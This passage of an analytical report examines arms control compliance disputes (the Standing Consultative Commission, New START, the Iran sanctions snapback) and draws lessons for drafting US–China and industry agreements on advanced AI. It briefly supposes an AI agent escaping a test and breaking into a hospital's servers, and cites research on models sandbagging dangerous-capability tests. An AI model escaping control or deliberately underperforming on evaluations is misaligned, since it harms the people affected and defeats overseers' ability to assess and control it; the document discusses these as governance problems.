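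These cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and the figure does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The naval treaties ended for a different reason, a change in the politics of Germany and Japan.

The theory explains why governments sign agreements that they know will leave some evidence unclear. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran would have refused full access because it might have given the United States a list of targets, though critics called the gap a defect. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms, which they note make agreements harder to sustain because a state that complies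 may be punished anyway.

### Honest mistakes or deliberate cheating

How much noncompliance to tolerate depends on why states break rules. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually intend to keep the agreements they sign, since they helped to write them. They attributed most failures to ambiguous language, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to carry out a large commitment. Sanctions are expensive and do little about these causes. The Chayeses therefore recommended managing compliance through reporting, discussion and technical help, and accepting adequate rather than perfect compliance.

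The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Russia finished in 2017, with foreign funding, and the United States finished in 2023. Expelling or sanctioning them would not have made the destruction any faster.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that good compliance records prove little, because states may be complying with agreements that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it requires a large change in behaviour. A deep agreement usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

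The game shows why both sides can cite the same record. Even the blurred rule works if cheating brings less than 0.4 points, because the states then have little to gain by cheating. An observer who saw them comply for a while under vague wording and weak enforcement might conclude that enforcement is unnecessary, but the arrangement would fail once the temptation grew past that point. Deep agreements may also be more valuable, which gives states more to lose by cheating, but their value may not grow as fast as the temptation.

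The US–Soviet record gives the Chayeses only partial support. O'Neill sorted twelve of the Reagan administration's accusations by what was in dispute. Six were mainly about facts, two were mainly about the meaning of a rule, two involved both, and two involved neither. Wording therefore mattered in at least four cases, but uncertainty about what the Soviet Union had done was more common. These were only accusations, and some were wrong. However, one of the factual disputes concerned the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which came from a secret weapons programme that technical help would not have ended.

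The two approaches can work together, because clearer definitions and practical help reduce false alarms and so make the remaining violations easier to punish. A chemical weapons stockpile that is past its destruction deadline is a different problem from a hidden factory, and a government that responds to both in the same way will either waste threats on delays or encourage cheating.

### Agreements that outlived violations

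Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States has often made new agreements with states that were breaking old ones, although many American officials have argued against doing so. It negotiated the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, and START, signed in 1991, while Soviet violations of earlier agreements remained unresolved. Other states also did not rush to copy violators. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to use such weapons, and North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead to a wave of new nuclear programmes.

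Egel and Vaynman add that a flawed agreement can still supply information. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. American officials had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but the flights helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. The United States could show the pictures to other governments without exposing an intelligence source. It gave up the flights when it left the treaty in 2020.

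They also favour penalties that a violator can reverse by returning to compliance. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed its members to restore, or "snap back", UN sanctions without leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in 2025. The procedure avoided a veto, but Russia and China denied that the restored sanctions were valid.

Some of Egel and Vaynman's examples are weaker than others. They say that Soviet violations did not bring down SALT II, but Reagan cited them when he ended American observance of the unratified treaty in 1986. The ABM Treaty did survive the Krasnoyarsk radar, but Washington was using START as leverage to get the radar removed. The treaty's survival is therefore evidence that a government can stay in an agreement while pressing for a remedy, but not that it can safely ignore violations.

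Critics see the same history as a series of mistakes. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, former Pentagon official David Trachtenberg (2025) argues that arms control between the United States and its main rivals is bound to fail, mainly because Russia and China want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve. He treats repeated cheating as evidence of this conflict and blames Washington for being slow to call out Russian violations. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least, because the hostility that makes an agreement necessary also keeps countries from reaching a useful one.

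Trachtenberg doubts the game's payoffs more than its alarm rates. If a rival gets at least as much from an arms race as from mutual restraint, it has nothing to lose when the agreement ends, and no monitoring system can deter it. Japan's departure from the naval treaties in the 1930s fits this argument. Trachtenberg's point about delay matters even if the payoffs are right, because detection does not deter unless a response follows, as Iklé argued.

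However, the claim that arms control must fail goes too far. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles held by two hostile powers and limited such missiles for three decades. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and offers an answer to Gray. A state signs nothing if it is almost certain its rival will cheat, and it may not need a formal agreement if it is almost certain its rival will cooperate. Agreements become more likely when political change makes a rival harder to predict. In 1987, American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks this doubt probably helped produce the INF Treaty, because an agreement with strict monitoring had become worth the risk.

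### Conditions for surviving divergent readings

When parties read a rule differently, one side will often act on its own reading while the other objects. The game and the historical cases suggest that the agreement is more likely to survive if the gains from the disputed conduct are small, slow, visible and reversible. Researchers have not tested these four conditions together, and there are few cases.

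When exploiting an ambiguous term would bring only a small gain, a party has little reason to do it, and the other side has little reason to leave the agreement if it does. The interwar navies could tolerate a ship slightly over the limit because it would not decide a battle. The SS-19 was a harder case because its size gave the Soviet Union a real military advantage. SALT I survived, but the dispute over the missile damaged support for arms control in Washington.

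When a violation takes a long time to produce a benefit, the other side has more time to respond and monitors have more chances to notice. Suppose a forbidden project takes four rounds to produce any benefit and has a 40 percent chance of setting off an alarm in each. The chance of at least one alarm before the project produces a benefit is 87 percent (1 − 0.6⁴). If the false-alarm rate is 2 percent per round, a state that complies has only an 8 percent chance of an alarm over the same period. The long wait for any benefit also helped the ABM Treaty survive the dispute over space-based lasers, but the Leap Day understanding had no such protection.

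When conduct is visible, the objecting side can tell how far its rival has gone, even if the two never agree on whether the conduct is legal. The United States could count SS-19 silos and plan accordingly, but it could not do the same with Soviet biological weapons. If a dispute over wording concerns something equally well hidden, each side has to guess how far the other is taking its own interpretation, and tends to guess pessimistically.

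Reversibility matters because ending an agreement is a weak threat against a state that can keep what it gained. Suppose that in the game, a state caught cheating keeps a lasting advantage and receives 2 points per round instead of 1 after the agreement collapses. Under the clear rule with a response to every alarm, cheating once is then worth about 23.1 points and complying 20.5, so the agreement fails even though the monitoring is as good as before. The Soviet Union could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the United States could then treat the matter as closed. But a state cannot give back what it learns from a missile test or a small nuclear explosion, so its rivals have more reason to settle what the rule means before the test.

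## Procedures for handling compliance disputes

To settle what a rule means before one of them acts on it, rivals need a way to raise the question. Many treaties therefore include procedures for clarifying wording, checking facts and responding to violations. The US–Soviet commission of 1972, New START and the UN sanctions on Iran show how such procedures work when the parties distrust each other.

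### The main devices

In an agreed statement, the parties record how they interpret a provision. A common understanding does the same less formally. Because every party accepts them, both are stronger than a declaration by one side, such as the American statement on heavy missiles. The parties can write them during negotiations or years after the treaty enters into force.

Texts agreed after a treaty is signed often come from a consultative commission, where delegations from each side meet in private, question each other and report home. The commission can adopt only what both sides accept, so a government that benefits from an ambiguity can block attempts to resolve it. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the INF Treaty's collapse partly to the parties' failure to make full use of their commission. They advise governments to raise concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, because governments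 are less willing to compromise once a dispute is public.

A data exchange gives the parties something specific to check. Each side regularly declares all the weapons that the treaty limits, and the other side inspects a selection. Suppose a state declares 20 missile bases but keeps more missiles than it has declared at two of them. If inspectors choose five bases at random, they have a 45 percent chance of visiting at least one of the two. These inspections can't find missiles at a 21st base that the state left off its list, but any missile there is a violation in itself, so one clear satellite photograph could be enough to prove it.

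A challenge inspection gives a party access to a place where no forbidden activity should be happening. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request one anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit, and only a three-quarters majority of the treaty's Executive Council can stop it. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, observes that states tend not to use this right when the suspect is backed by a great power, and proposes that an AI treaty trigger some inspections automatically.

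Treaties with many members often leave investigations to an international organisation, whose findings are harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation. In 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. A year later the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote, until it met several demands. A graduated penalty like this one starts below expulsion or withdrawal, and the violator can end it by complying.

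A party can also suspend a treaty, meaning it stops carrying out some or all of its obligations without leaving. International law allows this in response to a material breach. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw after a few months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### How many agreements have oversight

In a two-day research sprint in April 2026, about 60 people analysed a database of arms control agreements maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The short papers they published are less thorough than full studies.

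*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third they can only consult one another. The fourth level, no oversight, is the largest group, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 percent. One of the paper's headings describes this figure as 40 percent of all regulated weapons, but it is a share of agreements, and a treaty on thousands of missiles counts the same as a minor one.

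They also report that states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. However, their top level seems broader than its definition. It includes the INF Treaty and START, under which the two governments inspected each other, and the SALT agreements, which Mayhew and colleagues say relied entirely on national technical means.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states assigned inspection to the parties themselves in 95 percent of cases, while treaties with more members assigned it to an international body in 47 percent. Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements on six features, such as how much access inspectors have and whether inspections happen automatically. Their tool's ranking depends partly on how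 much weight the user gives each feature. These figures describe what treaties provide for, and a right to inspect may go unused for decades.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to help carry out that year's ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, and the delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission's mandate covered situations that "may be considered ambiguous" as well as questions of compliance, so either side could ask for an explanation without alleging a violation.

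Much of the commission's work was practical. For example, the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it dismantled one older launcher for each additional one, but it did not define dismantling. The commission wrote detailed procedures, which took effect in July 1974. Once a new submarine left port for sea trials, the Soviet Union had four months to disable the old launchers so thoroughly that restoring them would take at least as long as building new ones. The procedures were legally binding but set no new limits, so the US government did not ask the Senate to approve them.

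The United States first raised suspicions in the commission in early 1975 and had raised eight by 1979. One concerned new Soviet silos that might have held extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch-control facilities, and later evidence supported this. Another concerned an air-defence radar that the Soviet Union appeared to have tested against long-range missiles. The activity stopped after the Americans complained, but Soviet engineers kept whatever they had learned from the tests.

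The Soviet side had complaints too. Graybeal, the former American commissioner, considered only one legitimate, a complaint about shelters that covered American missile silos during construction. Another concerned 177 obsolete American launchers, and he thought the Soviets had raised it partly to keep the number of complaints even. SALT II later explicitly excluded those launchers.

In 1976 the commission dealt with an actual breach, when the Soviet Union missed the four-month deadline for dismantling about 41 old launchers. Before the United States could complain, the Soviet delegation admitted the delay and blamed technical problems. It promised that no more submarines with replacement missiles would begin sea trials until the dismantling was complete, and the Soviet Union eventually finished the work. At a 1979 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Graybeal called this the only clear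 violation he knew of.

Critics saw the same episode as a cover-up. In September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit of 740 launchers in August 1975, lied about its progress and fooled the State Department with excuses. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that the column had mixed up two events. In 1975 the Soviet Union was 23 launchers over the limit, but it had already begun dismantling 34 old ones, as the rules required. It missed the deadline only the following year. McCrory's account answered part of Anderson's charge, but officials deleted passages from the published testimony, so the public could not check the rest.

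Critics suspected the commission of hiding violations mainly because it worked in secret. Its rules barred publication of the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Melvin Laird, a former US defence secretary, wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had exaggerated, but readers had no public record to help them judge who was right.

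Delay was another complaint. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not raise the issue in the commission for almost two years. Analysts needed time to measure the missile, and officials disagreed about how to approach the problem. The Heritage Foundation notes that the President decided whether to raise a suspicion at all, so a case could stall in Washington before the Soviet side heard of it.

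The commissioners replied that privacy made it easier to solve problems. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, said that the Soviets would tolerate blunt talk in confidence, even about cheating, but reacted badly to public accusations. Several congressional committees were told of the resulting understandings. Graybeal agreed that talks should be private while they were under way, but suggested reconsidering whether to publish the results afterwards. Publishing them would have answered much of the criticism without exposing the discussions.

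The commission was still producing results in the 1980s. In June 1985 it reached two common understandings, one of them on the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*. But it could not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow had lost very little by admitting to a late dismantling, but it would have to give up the radar if it admitted what the radar was for.

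### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and created a Bilateral Consultative Commission to handle disputes.

The first serious dispute was about the treaty's wording. To meet the limits by February 2018, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. On the submarines, technicians appear to have removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tubes shut. Russia objected that the United States could reverse these changes. The United States answered that the treaty required converted launchers to be incapable of firing missiles but did not require the conversion to be permanent, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking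 them.

The treaty's protocol gave both sides some support. It let the converting side choose among several procedures, which favoured the United States, but it also required that the other side be able to confirm the result. If the result was unclear, the converting side had to give a demonstration, but the protocol did not specify what would happen if the other side remained unconvinced. Russia also wanted to count four American training silos. By Russia's count, the United States had left out 101 launchers and bombers.

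The commission never resolved the matter, but the two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. Russia knew exactly which launchers it was disputing and could inspect them. The military stakes were also modest, because the United States could in any case have added many warheads to missiles it openly counted.

A dispute about inspections did more damage. Both sides had stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to inspectors. Russia said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States, but the United States denied this. Russia then postponed the commission's November meeting. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing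 inspections and failing to meet.

On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American policy towards Ukraine and the old complaint about converted launchers. Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response.

Without inspections or data, compliance with the limits themselves became uncertain. The State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors' counts of the warheads on selected missiles would have made that judgment firmer. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had no formal agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

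The dispute over conversions was never resolved. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, count 30 converted B-52s in the active fleet. According to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, the US Air Force said soon after the treaty expired that it was ready to make all its B-52s nuclear-capable if ordered to. This supports Russia's claim that the conversions were reversible, but not its claim that the treaty prohibited reversible conversions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that each government will now tend to assume the worst about the other's forces, which both can enlarge fairly quickly by loading more warheads.

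### The "snapback" of sanctions on Iran

In 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran and provided for lifting UN sanctions. Its drafters wanted to prevent any permanent member from vetoing the return of sanctions, so they had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them.

Any state in the agreement could notify the Council that it believed another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The old sanctions would apply again 30 days later unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to keep them lifted. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025.

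Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day "snapback" process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), the three governments accused Iran of holding more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and of restricting inspectors. They had offered to extend the arrangement temporarily if Iran restored access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

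South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September. It needed nine votes and received four, with nine against and two abstentions. On 26 September, a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend Resolution 2231 for six months failed by the same margin. The states that accept the procedure say the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the snapback mechanism because they had broken their own commitments, partly by keeping national sanctions on Iran, and had not completed the agreement's dispute procedure. They therefore considered the notification void and the countdown to restoring UN sanctions never started. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) declared on behalf of Iran, Russia and China that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule,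 along with the Security Council's involvement.

Iran's UN mission cites as a precedent the United States' attempt to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. The United States argued that it still could because Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Almost every other Council member objected, including the European governments that used the procedure in 2025. The Council took no formal decision, although the mission says it confirmed that the United States had no standing. The comparison is also imperfect because the Europeans never left the agreement.

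The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. It lets any participant give notice if it believes another has seriously failed to perform, regardless of the notifying state's own record. The objection about the dispute procedure is stronger, because the 2015 agreement expects a complaining state to show that it tried in good faith to exhaust that procedure. The Europeans began it in January 2020, but the parties disagree about whether they finished it, and no court has ruled on the question.

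Governments have since acted on incompatible views of the law. Britain told the UN General Assembly on 1 October 2026 that the sanctions bind every member state, according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Russia maintains that the old sanctions resolutions never came back into force and calls the committee that oversees them illegitimate, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*.

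Under the snapback, permanent members could not veto the return of sanctions, but they could still veto later decisions about monitoring them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel that was supposed to track violations. Council members had also failed to agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, so the committee could not work. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that Western governments could set up their own monitoring team, as they did after Russia ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

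The facts have also become harder to establish. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran after Israeli and American attacks began in June 2025. On 9 September 2026 its board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council in October that he could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. About 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Russia and China deny that the Council still has grounds to consider the issue, and members had to vote on the agenda before the October meeting could begin, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

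### What each device can settle

| Device | Textual ambiguity | Evidential ambiguity | Deniable violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement or common understanding | Yes, if the parties can agree on a meaning | No | Removes excuses based on wording |
| Consultative commission | Sometimes, by producing an agreed text | Sometimes, if the suspected state explains itself | Rarely, but it offers a quiet way to stop |
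| Data exchange | No | Partly, by giving inspectors figures to check | Makes hidden weapons a false declaration as well |
| Challenge inspection | No | Often, if evidence remains at the site | Sometimes, if inspectors arrive quickly and have enough access |
| Third-party finding | Only if the parties accept the body's interpretation | Often, if it has access | Can convince other states even if the violator denies it |
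| Graduated penalty | No | No | Can make continued cheating costly once others accept the finding |
| Suspension or withdrawal | No | No, and it may reduce the evidence | No, but it frees the injured state to respond |

Examining every sealed Trident tube would not have shown Russian inspectors whether the treaty allowed the United States to seal the tubes that way. An agreed description of an acceptable conversion would have settled the question, and the two countries should have written it before the work began, when changing the method would have been cheaper.

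A commission is most useful when the suspected state is innocent or has little to lose by changing course. An innocent state wants to clear itself and may volunteer information that the other side cannot collect. A state that is hiding something valuable can use the meetings to stall. An agreement could limit such delays by giving either party the right to an inspection or an independent finding if they cannot settle a factual question within, say, 60 days.

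Choosing who can trigger a penalty involves a similar trade-off. Resolution 2231 let one state start the process based on its own belief that Iran was not complying. Russia and China therefore could not block it by disputing the evidence, so they disputed the accuser's right to act. Requiring a finding by an independent body would have made that objection harder to raise, but Iran could then have delayed the penalty by keeping inspectors out. If Iran, Russia and China had agreed in 2015, the drafters could have kept the fast procedure and specified that objections to the accuser's own conduct would not halt it.

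## Wording problems in agreements on frontier AI

When the United States and China reached an understanding on AI in September 2026, each government published its own account. In the dispute over sanctions on Iran, by contrast, all sides could at least argue about the same resolution.

The understanding came out of trade talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent left export controls on chips out of the proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and their governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents.

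### Two accounts of one understanding

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* gives the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* gives the Commerce Ministry's.

| | White House | Chinese ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | AI dialogue |
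| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November (Foreign Ministry); before the end of November (Commerce Ministry) |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | AI-related incidents |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept its own. This mild form of constructive ambiguity does no harm while the two governments are only talking, but it could matter in a later agreement. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually mean a system far more capable than any person. A limit on "super intelligence" could therefore apply to all AI systems, including today's chatbots, or to none that exist yet.

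The difference over dates is smaller, and neither country would abandon the dialogue over a few weeks. "By November" can mean before the month begins or before it ends, so a meeting on 30 November would satisfy both Chinese ministries but might be late under the American text.

The missing definition of an incident is more serious. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed alert system for incidents that threaten national security. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent used the phrase "serious incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*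 (2026).

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a hospital's servers in a third country and runs there for six hours before engineers stop it. Washington might see no reason to send an alert, because the agent threatens neither American nor Chinese national security. If Beijing then learned of the escape from a newspaper, it might regard the silence as a breach. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject for the talks, and Beijing could cite that in support of its complaint.

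A loose definition can help a warning channel, because either government can then use the channel for anything that worries it. But one side may treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing has happened. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has urged the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

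### The November exchange

The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. News coverage up to 4 December does not appear to confirm that it took place. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, said that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen earlier in November.

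They may have met in private. Either government could also argue that an exchange had already happened, because Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times had taken "next exchange" to refer to that meeting, and neither published text specifies who must attend.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence but not its definition.

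Bessent described another result on television the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several versions of it. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require a person to take part even when software chooses a patrol route, while under the last a commander could approve an offensive and leave every later strike to software.

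China's account was even broader. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden was narrower and clearer because it concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

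MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend using these talks for a modest exchange of technical practices instead of negotiating an arms-control-style deal. Loose wording does little harm in such an exchange because neither side has promised to limit anything. But a promise to keep people involved in military decisions is a limit, and two armed forces could sincerely follow it in incompatible ways.

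### The White House Accord

The US government has also relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

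The most important word to define in such a promise is "control". An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without judging whether they are strict enough. To judge strictness, the auditor needs a standard, such as a list of dangerous abilities that a model must not have at release. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that the audited company did not write. If each AI company sets its own standard, two companies could pass their audits while running very different risks.

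Under the accord, a company's board committee, its auditor and the official whom Trump promised to appoint as overseer could also each reach a different conclusion about whether the company has complied, and no court could enforce any of them.

### Banning an outcome

Negotiators who want binding limits could start by banning the result they fear. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, called in November for a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. A ban like this covers even methods of building AI that nobody has invented yet, so a developer can't escape it by changing technique.

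People disagree about what superintelligence is. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Under a ban on superintelligence, a state that adopted his description could build a system a hundred times as capable as people and claim to comply. An interpreter applying Article 31 of the Vienna Convention would look for the word's ordinary meaning, which is harder to find because of the public use of "super intelligence" for all AI.

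The parties may also learn of a breach too late. Developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. The Free Press Journal reports that Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned at a forum in Hong Kong that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A developer could therefore break an outcome ban without intending to. If the finished system were dangerous, the other side might have no time to respond.

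An outcome is more useful as an agreement's stated purpose. Interpreters could then refer to it when a more specific rule is unclear, as defenders of the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty did.

### Banning a capability

A more specific rule would forbid models with certain capabilities. At the same forum, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such a rule would address the danger more directly than a limit on computation, but someone would have to choose a test for these capabilities.

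Suppose States A and B ban any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. State A's testers give a model one hour and no special software, and it succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts. State B's testers give the same model a week and a set of hacking tools, and it succeeds in 40. The two states can disagree about whether the model is banned without either of them lying, because the rule doesn't specify the tools, the time or the success rate that counts as "can". Even a success rate of 2 percent may be dangerous, because an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

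A fixed public test would remove some of this uncertainty, but developers could then train a model to do badly on it. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that instructions alone could make leading models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. Governments could keep the test secret, but a state judged in violation would have reason to suspect its rival had written the test unfairly.

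Capabilities also change after testing. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model access to tools. Most of the techniques improved test results as much as using five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training did. A model that honestly passed a test in January could therefore fail it in June, so the agreement would have to specify when the developer must test it again.

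### Limiting training compute

How to measure training compute is a separate problem from deciding which computation belongs in the total.

Suppose a company in State A trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks). Some of the training text is synthetic data, which an older model generated using another 2 × 10^25 operations. The company had trained that older model with 5 × 10^25. The limit is 10^26, and both states accept all these figures.

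| Computation included | Total | Against a limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| First training stage | 7 × 10^25 | Below |
| First stage and fine-tuning | 9 × 10^25 | Below |
| The above and writing the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above |
| The above and training the older model | 1.6 × 10^26 | Above |

State B has a good argument for including the synthetic data, because otherwise a developer could move much of its work from training into preparing the data. The older model is harder to classify. The computation used to train it contributed to the new model if the company used distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers of another, often larger one. But if that computation counted toward the total of every distilled model, someone who used a laptop to train a small model on a chatbot's answers could exceed the limit.

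Linked training runs cause a similar problem. Two companies might each train part of a system and combine the parts later, or one company might train ten models and keep the best. A rule that counts only the successful run would reward a developer for splitting its work, while a rule that counts every experiment would penalise a cautious developer that runs many small tests before a large one.

None of these totals includes the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. Some models perform better when they use more of it, so two models with the same training total may differ considerably in what they can do.

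### The European Union's thresholds

The European Union has already had to answer several of these questions. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Developers may legally cross this threshold, but they must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025.

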